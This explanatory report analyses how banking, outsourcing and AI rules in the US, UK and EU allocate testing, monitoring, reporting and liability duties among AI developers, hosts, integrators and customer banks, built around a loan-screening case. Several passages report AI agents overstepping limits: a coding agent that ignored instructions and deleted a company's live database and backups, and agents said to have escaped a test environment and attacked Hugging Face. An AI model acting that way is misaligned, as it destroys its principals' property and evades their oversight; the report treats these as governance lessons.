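# How the legal category of an AI service decides who answers when the model fails

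## What a legal category decides and who stands behind an AI service

A business that uses an advanced AI model usually rents it. A developer has trained the model on very large amounts of text and other data, and the model runs on machines that the business does not own. The business's software sends requests and receives answers over the internet through a connection called an application programming interface (API). One general-purpose model can draft letters, write code and rank job applicants through the same API. The most capable of these models are called frontier models.

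Depending on the buyer and the use, the law can treat the same AI service as software, a bank's model, an outsourced service, a service from a critical supplier to the financial system, a regulated AI system or a product. Each legal category consists of a definition, found in a statute, a regulator's rulebook or a line of court decisions, and the duties that apply to anything that meets it. The category matters because several companies are involved in producing every answer the model gives, and each category places its duties on a different one.

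### The four parties and what each can see and change

The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The host is a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that runs the model on its platform and often sells access to it. The integrator is a software company that builds an application on someone else's model. The customer firm uses that application in its own work, and is often a bank, an insurer or another business with its own regulator. Some writers call the integrator the "deployer", and the EU AI Act uses two roles, provider and deployer, which don't match these four one-to-one.

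Not every sale involves all four. An integrator or a customer firm can connect to the developer's own API, in which case the developer is also the host, or it can reach the same model through a cloud platform under a contract with the host. A customer firm that buys a finished application deals with the integrator, who has already picked the model and the host. A customer firm can also download a model whose developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and run it in-house. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes this as a user acting as its own host, with a self-contained system on its premises. One company can also fill more than one role. A developer may also run a distribution platform, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out, and Anthropic both trains the Claude models and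 sells Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on them.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture". They say developers know their models' limits and common faults but not how buyers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm happens, often with less technical skill than the developer. The customer firm understands its own use best but may not know about faults that somebody found further up the chain. Some of these gaps come from commercial secrecy, but sharing documents would not close all of them, because certain risks appear only when the separate pieces run together.

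When Anthropic's models are sold through Bedrock, a platform run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the company that knows most about the models' faults does not see the traffic in which a fault would show. Model developers cannot enter the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For three recent models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps customers' prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to its *Data retention* page. Anthropic requires that review as a condition of access, but AWS does not pass the content on to Anthropic. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no prompts or outputs. Buying directly from Anthropic only partly solves the problem. When Anthropic investigated a run of bad answers in 2025, its own privacy practices made the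 investigation harder, as Willison (2025) noted.

Each party can also change the service at its own layer. The developer can retrain the model or release a new version under an old name. The host can add filters or run the model at lower numerical precision. The integrator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request, and picks the tools and data the model can use. The customer firm can change whatever settings the integrator offers.

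As a result, one model can behave differently depending on where a business buys it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers and seven hosts. They report that Microsoft's Azure switches on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. AWS listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Anthropic came closest, by naming the exact version it had tested.

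A buyer can slow these changes but seldom stop them. On Azure, Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments take each new default version automatically, switch when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and warns that the model's behaviour may change. A customer that refuses automatic upgrades keeps its old version until the retirement date, when the deployment stops working. Microsoft sends retirement notices to whoever holds the Azure subscription. If that is the integrator, the bank using the service learns of the change only if the integrator tells it.

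Running open weights in-house is the exception, since nobody upstream can alter a copy on the firm's own machines. Renting an open model from a host does not bring the same stability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent hourly requests to 189 model endpoints for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned with each answer. The test found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked two of the hosts for details, both declined, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

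### Four questions, before and after harm

For anyone in this chain, a legal category can decide four things: who must check the model before use, who must monitor it afterwards, who must report a failure and to whom, and who pays for the harm. These duties may fall on different companies, and few categories cover all four. For example, a rule that requires a bank to test its models does not compensate an applicant whom the bank wrongly turned down, and making a manufacturer pay for defects may not settle who should have monitored the model.

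The first three questions fall mainly under rules that apply before harm occurs. One instrument is the conformity assessment, a check against set requirements that certain systems must pass before they go on the market. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that the EU's version also sets a baseline against which authorities can later judge whether a change was foreseen. The other instrument is supervision, in which a regulator continuously oversees a firm, reads its records and can demand corrections even if nobody has suffered a loss. A supervisor can also fine a firm after something has gone wrong, but the fine does not in itself compensate the person harmed.

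Liability determines who must compensate a claimant for an injury or loss. Epstein Becker Green, an American law firm, describes two main routes to compensation. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. In both cases, the court examines one past event, and three or four companies may hold the evidence.

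The two kinds of rule can conflict. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates records that later prove it knew of a problem, while a firm that monitors little can claim it didn't know. If the law decided only who pays, some firms would have a reason not to monitor. A separate duty to monitor removes that option, at least formally.

A harder problem is giving each duty to a company that has the power to carry it out. With a model that does one task, the developer and user often work together and can foresee most of what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm, with more specialised companies in between. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against placing every duty on the last company in the chain, the one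 with a customer and a regulator, because suppliers of ordinary software have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had no practical control. Some faults are also easier to fix at the source. For example, preventing a model from repeating sensitive training data is more reliable when it is done once, in the model, than when every integrator builds its own safeguard.

### Four ways a model can fail

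An outage is the easiest failure to recognise. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance error at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for some users between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) then listed its remedies: more backup regions, faster rerouting of traffic, better capacity planning, safeguards at the provider and more recovery practice. Six weeks later, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down for some users within hours of each other. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported no confirmed common cause.

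A silent change, which Abraham and Bucknall describe as one that materially affects what users get without public disclosure, is harder to see because the service keeps responding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept one name on its API for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Even an announced update can change behaviour in ways that nobody announced. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), developers' release notes rarely indicate whether a new version will still behave as integrators' applications require, so integrators find out afterwards.

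A model can produce output that injures somebody or costs them money even when it works as it did on the day of release. In a March 2026 lawsuit described by Epstein Becker Green, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT's help to a person litigating without a lawyer interfered with a contract and abused the court process. Harmful output can also coincide with a silent change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the consumer website, the average score rose from 33 to 71 in two weeks with no documented change of version. Through the API it stayed at about 25, so a business that tested only the API would not have detected the rise.

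The fourth kind of failure requires an agent, a model with tools that let it act as well as answer. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company that serves car-rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. During a routine task, it found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix the problem on its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* (2026) entry, it used an access token with very broad permissions to delete the data and its backups at Railway, the cloud company that stored them. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway later restored the data and tightened its deletion rules. The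 developer (Anthropic), the integrator (Cursor), the cloud company (Railway) and the customer (PocketOS) each had some part in the event, and any of the last three could have limited the damage with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion.

Tests for outages reveal very little about the other three. They measure whether requests get a response, how fast, and how quickly the service recovers when a data centre fails, so a model that has begun to give bad answers easily passes. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) notice disclosed that a bug had degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September 2025. An uptime monitor would not have detected this. Even a good recovery plan can change how a service behaves, because an integrator that switches to the same model at another host during an outage may also switch to different filters.

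Tests of behaviour address the right thing but miss a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding assistant worse, though the API was unaffected. One, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own daily use. Another, an instruction to keep answers short, raised no warning in weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of evaluations, run after users had complained, showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company had full access to its own product and still needed users to tell it something was wrong. A bank two or three contracts away from the developer has much less information. Testing answers would not have helped PocketOS much either, because the damage there depended on what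 an access token allowed.

### A bank, an update and a consumer app

A single case makes it easier to compare the categories. A bank screens loan applicants with an assistant that an integrator built on a frontier model, which it reaches through a cloud host. After the model's developer updates it, the assistant begins to reject sound applications, although the service stays up throughout.

In a variant there is no bank. The same model runs a consumer chat app, and a user is injured.

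The bank case resembles one of Schnurr's, in which a retailer's tool for screening job applicants changes in accuracy after its vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. In Schnurr's analysis, whether the replacement requires a new assessment depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

The bank's assistant can fall into several legal categories at once, each with its own duties. It may be a model under banking rules, an outsourced service under another part of the same rulebook, and a regulated AI system under a general statute. A regulator classifies the assistant for the purposes of its own rules, and that classification does not bind a court deciding who pays for an injury. The court applies liability law to the facts of the case. Epstein Becker Green expects American courts to assess AI feature by feature, and advises clients for now to treat it as both a product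 and a service.

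## When a bank must validate an AI system as a model

Bank supervisors were writing about "models" long before companies sold access to language models. They meant tools such as a scorecard that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or a formula that prices a bond. Such a tool can run exactly as its programmers intended and still give bad answers, because its assumptions were poor or borrowers have changed since it was built. Banks guard against this with a set of checks called model risk management.

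Ordinary software gets different checks. Under change control, a team writes down what a change should do, tests it, has someone approve the release and keeps the old version in case the new one fails. Security testers look for holes an attacker could use. These checks test whether the software meets its specification, but they don't require anyone to ask whether the specification is a sensible way to decide who gets a loan.

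When a tool counts as a model, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other federal agencies in April 2026, sets out the usual steps for the bank. The bank lists the model in an inventory. Before first use, it normally validates the model by examining its design and assumptions (conceptual soundness) and comparing its outputs with actual results (outcomes analysis). After approving the model, the bank monitors whether it still performs well as products, customers and markets change. Throughout, the agencies look for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. The amount of work depends on how important the model is. For an immaterial model, listing and monitoring it may be enough.

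Unlike an uptime target, these steps cover how a model behaves, but only for the bank's purposes. Someone validating a credit model checks whether it predicts repayment, and has no particular reason to test whether the underlying AI refuses harmful requests.

### From SR 11-7 to the 2026 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, commonly known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

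The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the 2026 guidance as more flexible than SR 11-7, with a narrower definition of "model". SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The new definition adds "complex" and drops "mathematical". It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year under SR 11-7, but the timing can now vary with the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

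The important change for AI is in a footnote, which excludes generative and agentic models from the guidance. The reason given in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's principles apply only to traditional statistical models and to other kinds of AI. The agencies also said that they planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

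Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* interprets it as a sign that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework, and rejects the common view that regulators are stepping back. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Both readings fit the footnote, which says only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

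A large bank that scores applicants with a conventional regression has detailed guidance on how to validate it. If the bank replaces the regression with a frontier model, which is harder to understand, it has one sentence of guidance. A system that combines the two kinds of model is only partly covered. If a language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. A misread payslip therefore falls under the guidance only as a problem with the scorecard's input data.

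### What binds a bank

A bank does not break a rule by departing from the guidance, even for a conventional model. The agencies call the guidance neither enforceable nor prescriptive, and promise that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

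So the binding duties come from elsewhere, and they apply whether or not the tool is a model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender must be able to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision, whether it used a scorecard, a language model or a loan officer. The bank's duty to operate safely and soundly also covers any tool. Rules on outsourcing set the general duties that apply to its vendors.

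In the United States, the model category therefore mostly adds a method. It gives banks and examiners a shared standard for competent checking, and an examiner who wants to call a practice unsound can at least compare it with that standard. The OCC's examiners had no such reference for generative AI until November 2026.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, in news release 2026-97. The accompanying bulletin is OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its title follows an executive order that uses "Super Intelligence" to mean what the law has so far called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 already covers the rest.

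It has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars but appear only once below. The last column draws on a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner may look at |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | What the system may do, who may use it, which data it can reach |
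| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What a failure would cost, and whether the bank could reverse it |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Who approves an output before the bank acts on it, and how wide an agent's permissions are |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the system, and whether monitoring picks up rare but serious errors |
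| Resilience | Operational resilience | How the bank would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the controls still work |

Only the resilience pillar is mainly about keeping the business running. Most of the others cover what the system does, including what an agent is allowed to do. If a company like PocketOS had been a bank, an examiner using these pillars would have asked about the access token.

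The OCC suggests that banks sort AI uses into tiers based on the consequences of failure, how much authority the AI has, and how closely people oversee it, more than on technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Bulletin 2026-13 instead applies its guidance based on the technique used. Under that bulletin, the payment agent might not count as a model, and the drafting tool would be out of scope because it is generative.

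The vendor component is in the assurance pillar, alongside testing and audit, which suggests that examiners will treat what a bank knows about its supplier as evidence that the bank's controls work. Bought models also come up under model risk management, where, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a system changes and how much it relies on models that a third party keeps updating. That is the closest any of the three agencies has come to describing how to validate a rented frontier model, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

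The OCC says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can create or worsen credit, compliance or operational risk, and the bank should manage it as part of those risks. Banks therefore do not need a parallel bureaucracy or a separate risk appetite for AI. But the OCC also does not require them to aggregate AI risk, so a bank may fail to assess the combined risk of using the same model in lending, fraud detection and customer service.

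None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. They will probably do so anyway, because they can see the questions in advance. Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own version. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

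### The British version

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its five principles in SS1/23, a 2023 supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model underperforms. The statement does not exclude generative AI. Its definition of a model also covers methods with qualitative output, so a tool that returns "decline" and a paragraph of reasons can qualify.

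The PRA expects a bank that buys a model from a vendor to satisfy itself that the model meets the bank's own validation standards, and to monitor it against the bank's own outcomes. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility for model risk management. Like the American guidance, SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, though binding rules on risk control and on senior managers back it. It applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models, which excludes many smaller lenders.

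In 2026 British officials put more weight on that senior responsibility. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider retaining overall accountability more important than putting a person in the loop. In October the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator, published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision. Together with SS1/23, this leaves a large British bank less room than an American one to argue that its frontier model doesn't count as a "model".

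### Testing a model the bank cannot open

A bank that rents a frontier model cannot inspect its weights, does not know what data the developer trained it on, and may not be able to keep the version it tested. The agencies anticipated part of this problem for conventional vendor models. They accept that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. With a frontier model, the bank has little to read beyond what the developer has published.

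A supplier's secrecy about training data and model changes probably matters more to a bank than its secrecy about code and weights. Google, which sells such models and has an interest in the answer, argues in *Applying existing AI/ML model risk management guidance* that a bank needs enough documentation to use and validate a model and to understand its logic, and that disclosing code is unnecessary and would discourage suppliers. It is probably right about code and weights, because most validators would learn very little from them. A witness named Lau, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking's AI Promise and Pitfalls*, said it is impossible to determine exactly how or why a generative model gave a particular response. But a bank could use the training data and notice of changes, and it has neither. Two bank trade groups have proposed a "nutrition label" for AI agents that would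 list purpose, data dependencies and safeguards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, but they want it to be voluntary.

Conceptual soundness is thus the weakest part of any validation of a bought model. Even for conventional models, the 2026 guidance allows substitutes such as benchmarking against other models. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) goes further for generative AI and advises supervisors and banks to focus on outcomes more than on processes. One reason it gives is that users can word a request to a language model however they like. A validator therefore has to vary the wording as well as the applicant, which makes the test much larger.

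A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the loan. If a model starts rejecting sound applicants, those rejections produce no defaults, and the loans it does approve may perform better than before. Ordinary outcomes analysis would miss the failure in the bank case, or even record it as an improvement.

A fixed regression set avoids this problem. The bank keeps a file of past applications with known outcomes and runs it through the assistant before and after each update. Suppose the file holds 1,000 borrowers who repaid, and the old version approves 900 of them while the new one approves 840. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, the bank counts the decisions that changed. If 70 went from approval to rejection and 10 went the other way, 80 changed. If the update had made no difference and the changes were random, the two directions should roughly balance,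 with a typical gap of about 9 (the square root of 80). The actual gap of 60 is almost seven times that, so chance is a very poor explanation.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the bank should first run the old version twice on the same cases to learn how many decisions change without an update. The cases must include applicants who defaulted, or a model that approves everyone would pass. The bank also has to test on a schedule as well as after announced updates, because developers and hosts do not announce every change. Running a small set of cases every day would catch a large shift quickly, and the bank could run the full set if something looks wrong.

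These tests are limited because old applications provide little evidence about new kinds of borrower and include only people approved under an earlier process. The bank also can't repair the faults it finds. The guidance mentions recalibrating or redeveloping a model that deteriorates, but only the developer can do that here. The bank can send rejections to a loan officer, ask the integrator to change the instructions or return to an older version, or stop using the tool. The consultant Meghji recommends putting AI through the bank's existing model programme and, where that programme falls short, recording the gap and the control that compensates for it. Although recording a gap doesn't close it, this is sensible advice for a bank with a working programme.

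### Whether examiners need more power

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, most of them from states, called on Congress to regulate AI immediately. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security among the things they consider under threat. They want federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with public findings, safety decisions free of profit pressure, international cooperation on the pace of development, and no federal override of state law. Their main example, which did not involve a bank, was a July attack on the AI repository Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a test environment.

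Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's letter with the federal banking agencies' decision to place agentic AI outside their guidance. The two don't entirely conflict, because the attorneys general mostly want duties on developers, whom the banking guidance has never covered. But the attorneys general's first demand would help banks validate models, since a bank cannot itself test how a frontier model behaves outside the bank's own uses.

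By contrast, Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, instead blames outdated supervisory frameworks for delaying useful AI tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wants a single federal framework that overrides state laws. The attorneys general asked Congress to rule out such a framework.

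Harker is right that an examiner can already ask a bank almost anything about its AI, but it is less certain what the examiner can do about a bad answer. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework can support a criticism alone, so the examiner has to show a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Federal regulators have also made supervisory criticism harder to justify in general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked them to reverse that change, citing AI-enabled risks. If they don't, examiners will have few ways to require better answers before applicants are harmed.

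### The loan assistant after its update

The assistant in the bank case runs on a generative model, so an American bank of any size can treat it as outside Bulletin 2026-13. An OCC examiner would probably still place it in a high tier, because it affects who gets credit. The examiner might ask whether the bank tested it before use and after material changes, who reviews rejections, and how the bank would notice a shift. A large British bank would find it hard to keep the assistant out of its model inventory, and the PRA would expect independent validation.

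In both countries the bank must do the checking and monitoring. If the integrator passes on the developer's notice, the bank can rerun its file of old applications and stop the assistant within a day or so. Without the notice, it depends on its own scheduled tests. Under these rules, the developer that made the change, the host and the integrator owe the bank only what it has obtained by contract. The model rules don't require the bank to report the failure to a supervisor or compensate the people it turned down. The consumer chat app involves no bank, so these rules don't require anyone to validate its model.

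## When buying an AI service counts as outsourcing

Financial regulators also tell a bank what it must obtain by contract when it outsources part of its work. Their central rule is that a regulated firm may outsource an activity but not its responsibility for it. If a supplier's software unlawfully rejects an applicant, the supervisor treats the rejection as the bank's own. Without this rule, a bank could escape its duties by outsourcing the work they apply to, and its supervisor would have to pursue software companies that hold no banking licence.

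The EU made the rule binding in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation on technology risk that has applied to most kinds of financial firm since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its obligations. In the UK, the PRA sets out the same principle in SS2/21, a 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing and other third-party arrangements. The three American banking agencies also set it out in their June 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships, which, like their guidance on models, doesn't bind banks.

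In the United States, the outsourcing category partly fills the gap that the model guidance leaves for generative AI. Whether the third-party guidance applies depends on who supplies a service, regardless of the technique used, so a bank that buys a frontier model has many pages of guidance on choosing and monitoring the vendor.

### Which purchases count

DORA's supplier rules apply to information and communication technology (ICT) services. The definition covers "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users "on an ongoing basis". ESMA, the EU's markets authority, rejected a question about whether a service must be both digital and a data service to qualify. The answer hardly matters for a rented model, because it receives and returns data over a digital connection.

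The definition is deliberately broad so that it can keep pace with new technology, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In January 2025, the European Commission narrowed it for services that regulated firms provide to each other. If a payment company sells a bank a regulated financial service that includes technology, the bank can generally treat the whole package as a financial service. A fraud score delivered this way may fall outside DORA's supplier rules even if a frontier model produced it.

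How much a firm must do depends on whether the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would materially impair the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial law. Because this test includes "defective" performance, it covers bad decisions as well as outages. Firms classify the function rather than the software, so the same model can support a critical function, such as lending, and a non-critical one, such as producing the staff newsletter.

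The British definition of outsourcing is narrower, covering only a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise undertake itself. The PRA limits the effect of this by expecting firms to assess every third-party arrangement for materiality, and to put comparable controls on the material ones whether or not they count as outsourcing. The American guidance covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity, by contract or otherwise. It expects more care over critical activities, including those where a supplier's failure would significantly affect customers.

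The table applies these definitions to four common arrangements. The answers are interpretations of the rules for typical cases, and an unusual contract could change them.

| Arrangement | EU (DORA) | UK (SS2/21) | US (2023 guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API bought from the developer | ICT service, with the developer as direct supplier | Outsourcing if the model does work the bank would otherwise do | Third-party relationship with the developer |
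| Model on a cloud platform | ICT service, with the host as direct supplier | Same test, applied to the host | Third-party relationship with the host |
| AI feature added to software already bought | Part of an existing ICT service | Existing arrangement that may become material | Existing relationship that may become riskier |
| Open weights run in-house | Probably not an ICT service, unless a supplier maintains the model | A product, normally outside outsourcing | Little or no continuing relationship |

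The developer's legal position is unclear when a bank uses a model through a cloud platform. On Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, the developer may have licensed it to AWS without performing any service for the bank. The EU's rules for recording suppliers, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 1 Definitions* (2024), describe a supply chain as a sequence of contracts connected with the service, which seems broad enough to include such a licence. But DORA's controls on subcontractors apply to companies that provide ICT services, and a developer that has only supplied the model's weights can argue that it provides none. The controls could then fail to cover the company that decides how the model's next version behaves.

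Banks are most likely to overlook an AI feature added to software they already use. Suppose a bank vetted a document-management program years ago, and the vendor now switches on an assistant that summarises loan files. Because the bank signs no new contract, its procurement staff may never review the assistant. If loan officers start relying on the summaries, the program has begun to support a critical function. DORA expects the bank to reassess the contract, but the bank can do so only if someone notices that the program's role has changed.

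SS2/21 gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models and open-source software as examples of purchases that normally don't count as outsourcing. A bank that uses an open-weight model still has a general duty to manage its own technology, but it has no supplier to question about the training data or to call when the model fails. If the bank runs the model on rented machines, the cloud contract is for an ICT service, but the model itself probably isn't one.

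### From due diligence to the exit plan

Before signing, a firm subject to DORA must determine whether the service will support a critical or important function, assess the risks, check for conflicts of interest and make sure the supplier is suitable. It may contract only with suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards. A careful bank will also run its own cases through the model, although DORA's due-diligence rules don't specifically require this. Due diligence before signing can't reveal a change made a year later, but the test results give the bank a baseline for comparing later versions.

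The firm then enters the contract in a register, which its supervisor can demand in full. The register identifies the supplier, the function that the service supports and, for critical functions, the subcontractors that underpin the service. The official template sorts services into types, such as data analysis and software as a service, but has no separate type for AI models. Because the register records companies and contracts rather than how a service behaves, an update to the model doesn't change it. When a model fails, the register is mainly useful for looking up which of a bank's functions depend on the affected supplier.

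The contract terms could reveal much more. Article 30 requires every ICT contract to describe the service, where the supplier will process data, how it will protect that data, the service levels and the grounds for termination. The supplier must also help when an incident occurs and cooperate with the firm's supervisor. For critical or important functions, the contract must also set precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets and require the supplier to give notice of any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

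The effect of those two terms depends on what the parties choose to measure. If the contract promises only that the API will respond 99.9% of the time, the supplier can change the model without putting that target at risk, so this clause doesn't require it to announce the change. If the contract also sets a minimum score on a fixed set of test cases, the supplier must warn the bank about a new version that would miss that score. DORA allows both contracts, though the second better fits its requirement for qualitative targets. Whether a bank can get the second depends mostly on its bargaining power.

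Audit rights for critical functions are very wide on paper. The firm, its appointed auditor and the supervisor all get unrestricted rights of access and inspection, though the parties can agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. An auditor could find a change in the model's behaviour by asking for release records and the test results of successive versions, but not by checking security certificates and visiting a data centre. Audits are also periodic, so the auditor may not find the change until months after the update. The rights come from a contract with the direct supplier, so a bank that buys from an integrator cannot use them to question the developer unless the integrator obtained matching rights further up the supply chain.

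The EU added detailed rules on subcontractors in 2025. When a service supports a critical function, the firm decides whether its supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier must give notice of material changes to its subcontracting, and the firm can object and end the contract if the supplier goes ahead anyway. Under these rules, a bank could learn that an integrator is switching to another developer's model, if the developer counts as a subcontractor. The rules require no notice when the same developer releases a new version, because the list of subcontractors stays the same.

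DORA's incident-reporting rules may not cover an unannounced model update that causes wrong rejections. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an event, unplanned by the financial firm, that "compromises the security of the network and information systems" and harms data or the firm's services. The bank didn't plan the update, and wrong rejections harm its service, but nobody has broken into anything, and the systems are working as their operators intend. A bank could argue that bad output damages the integrity of the service, but that would stretch the meaning of "security" a long way. The incident must also be major to be reportable, which means it must have a high adverse impact on the systems that support critical or important functions.

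If an event qualifies, the firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it. The American rule for banks is similar, but it sets a limit of 36 hours and defines an incident by harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information. An outage of an AI service can meet these tests, but a decline in the quality of its answers usually won't.

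EU supervisors already receive many reports about ordinary failures, not just cyberattacks. Sikder (2026), in *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*, reports that firms reported 3,383 major incidents in the first annual overview, of which only about 10% were cyber incidents. A wider definition could therefore bring in serious model failures without a new reporting system.

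Finally, DORA requires an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The plan must account for a possible "deterioration of the quality" of the service, as well as the supplier's collapse, and the firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. The plan determines what the bank can do after finding a change in the model, though it doesn't help the bank detect one. If the bank switched to a second frontier model, it would have to test that model's unfamiliar behaviours from the beginning. For loan screening, an old scorecard and enough trained loan officers are probably a safer fallback.

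### The July 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 31 July 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, markets and insurance, explained how they expect financial firms to deal with frontier models. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) is almost entirely about cyber risk, although its title refers to all technology risk from these models. The ESAs worry that attackers will use frontier models to find and exploit software flaws faster than firms can repair them, and that a flaw in shared infrastructure could hit many firms at once. The European Systemic Risk Board had warned about the same subject in June.

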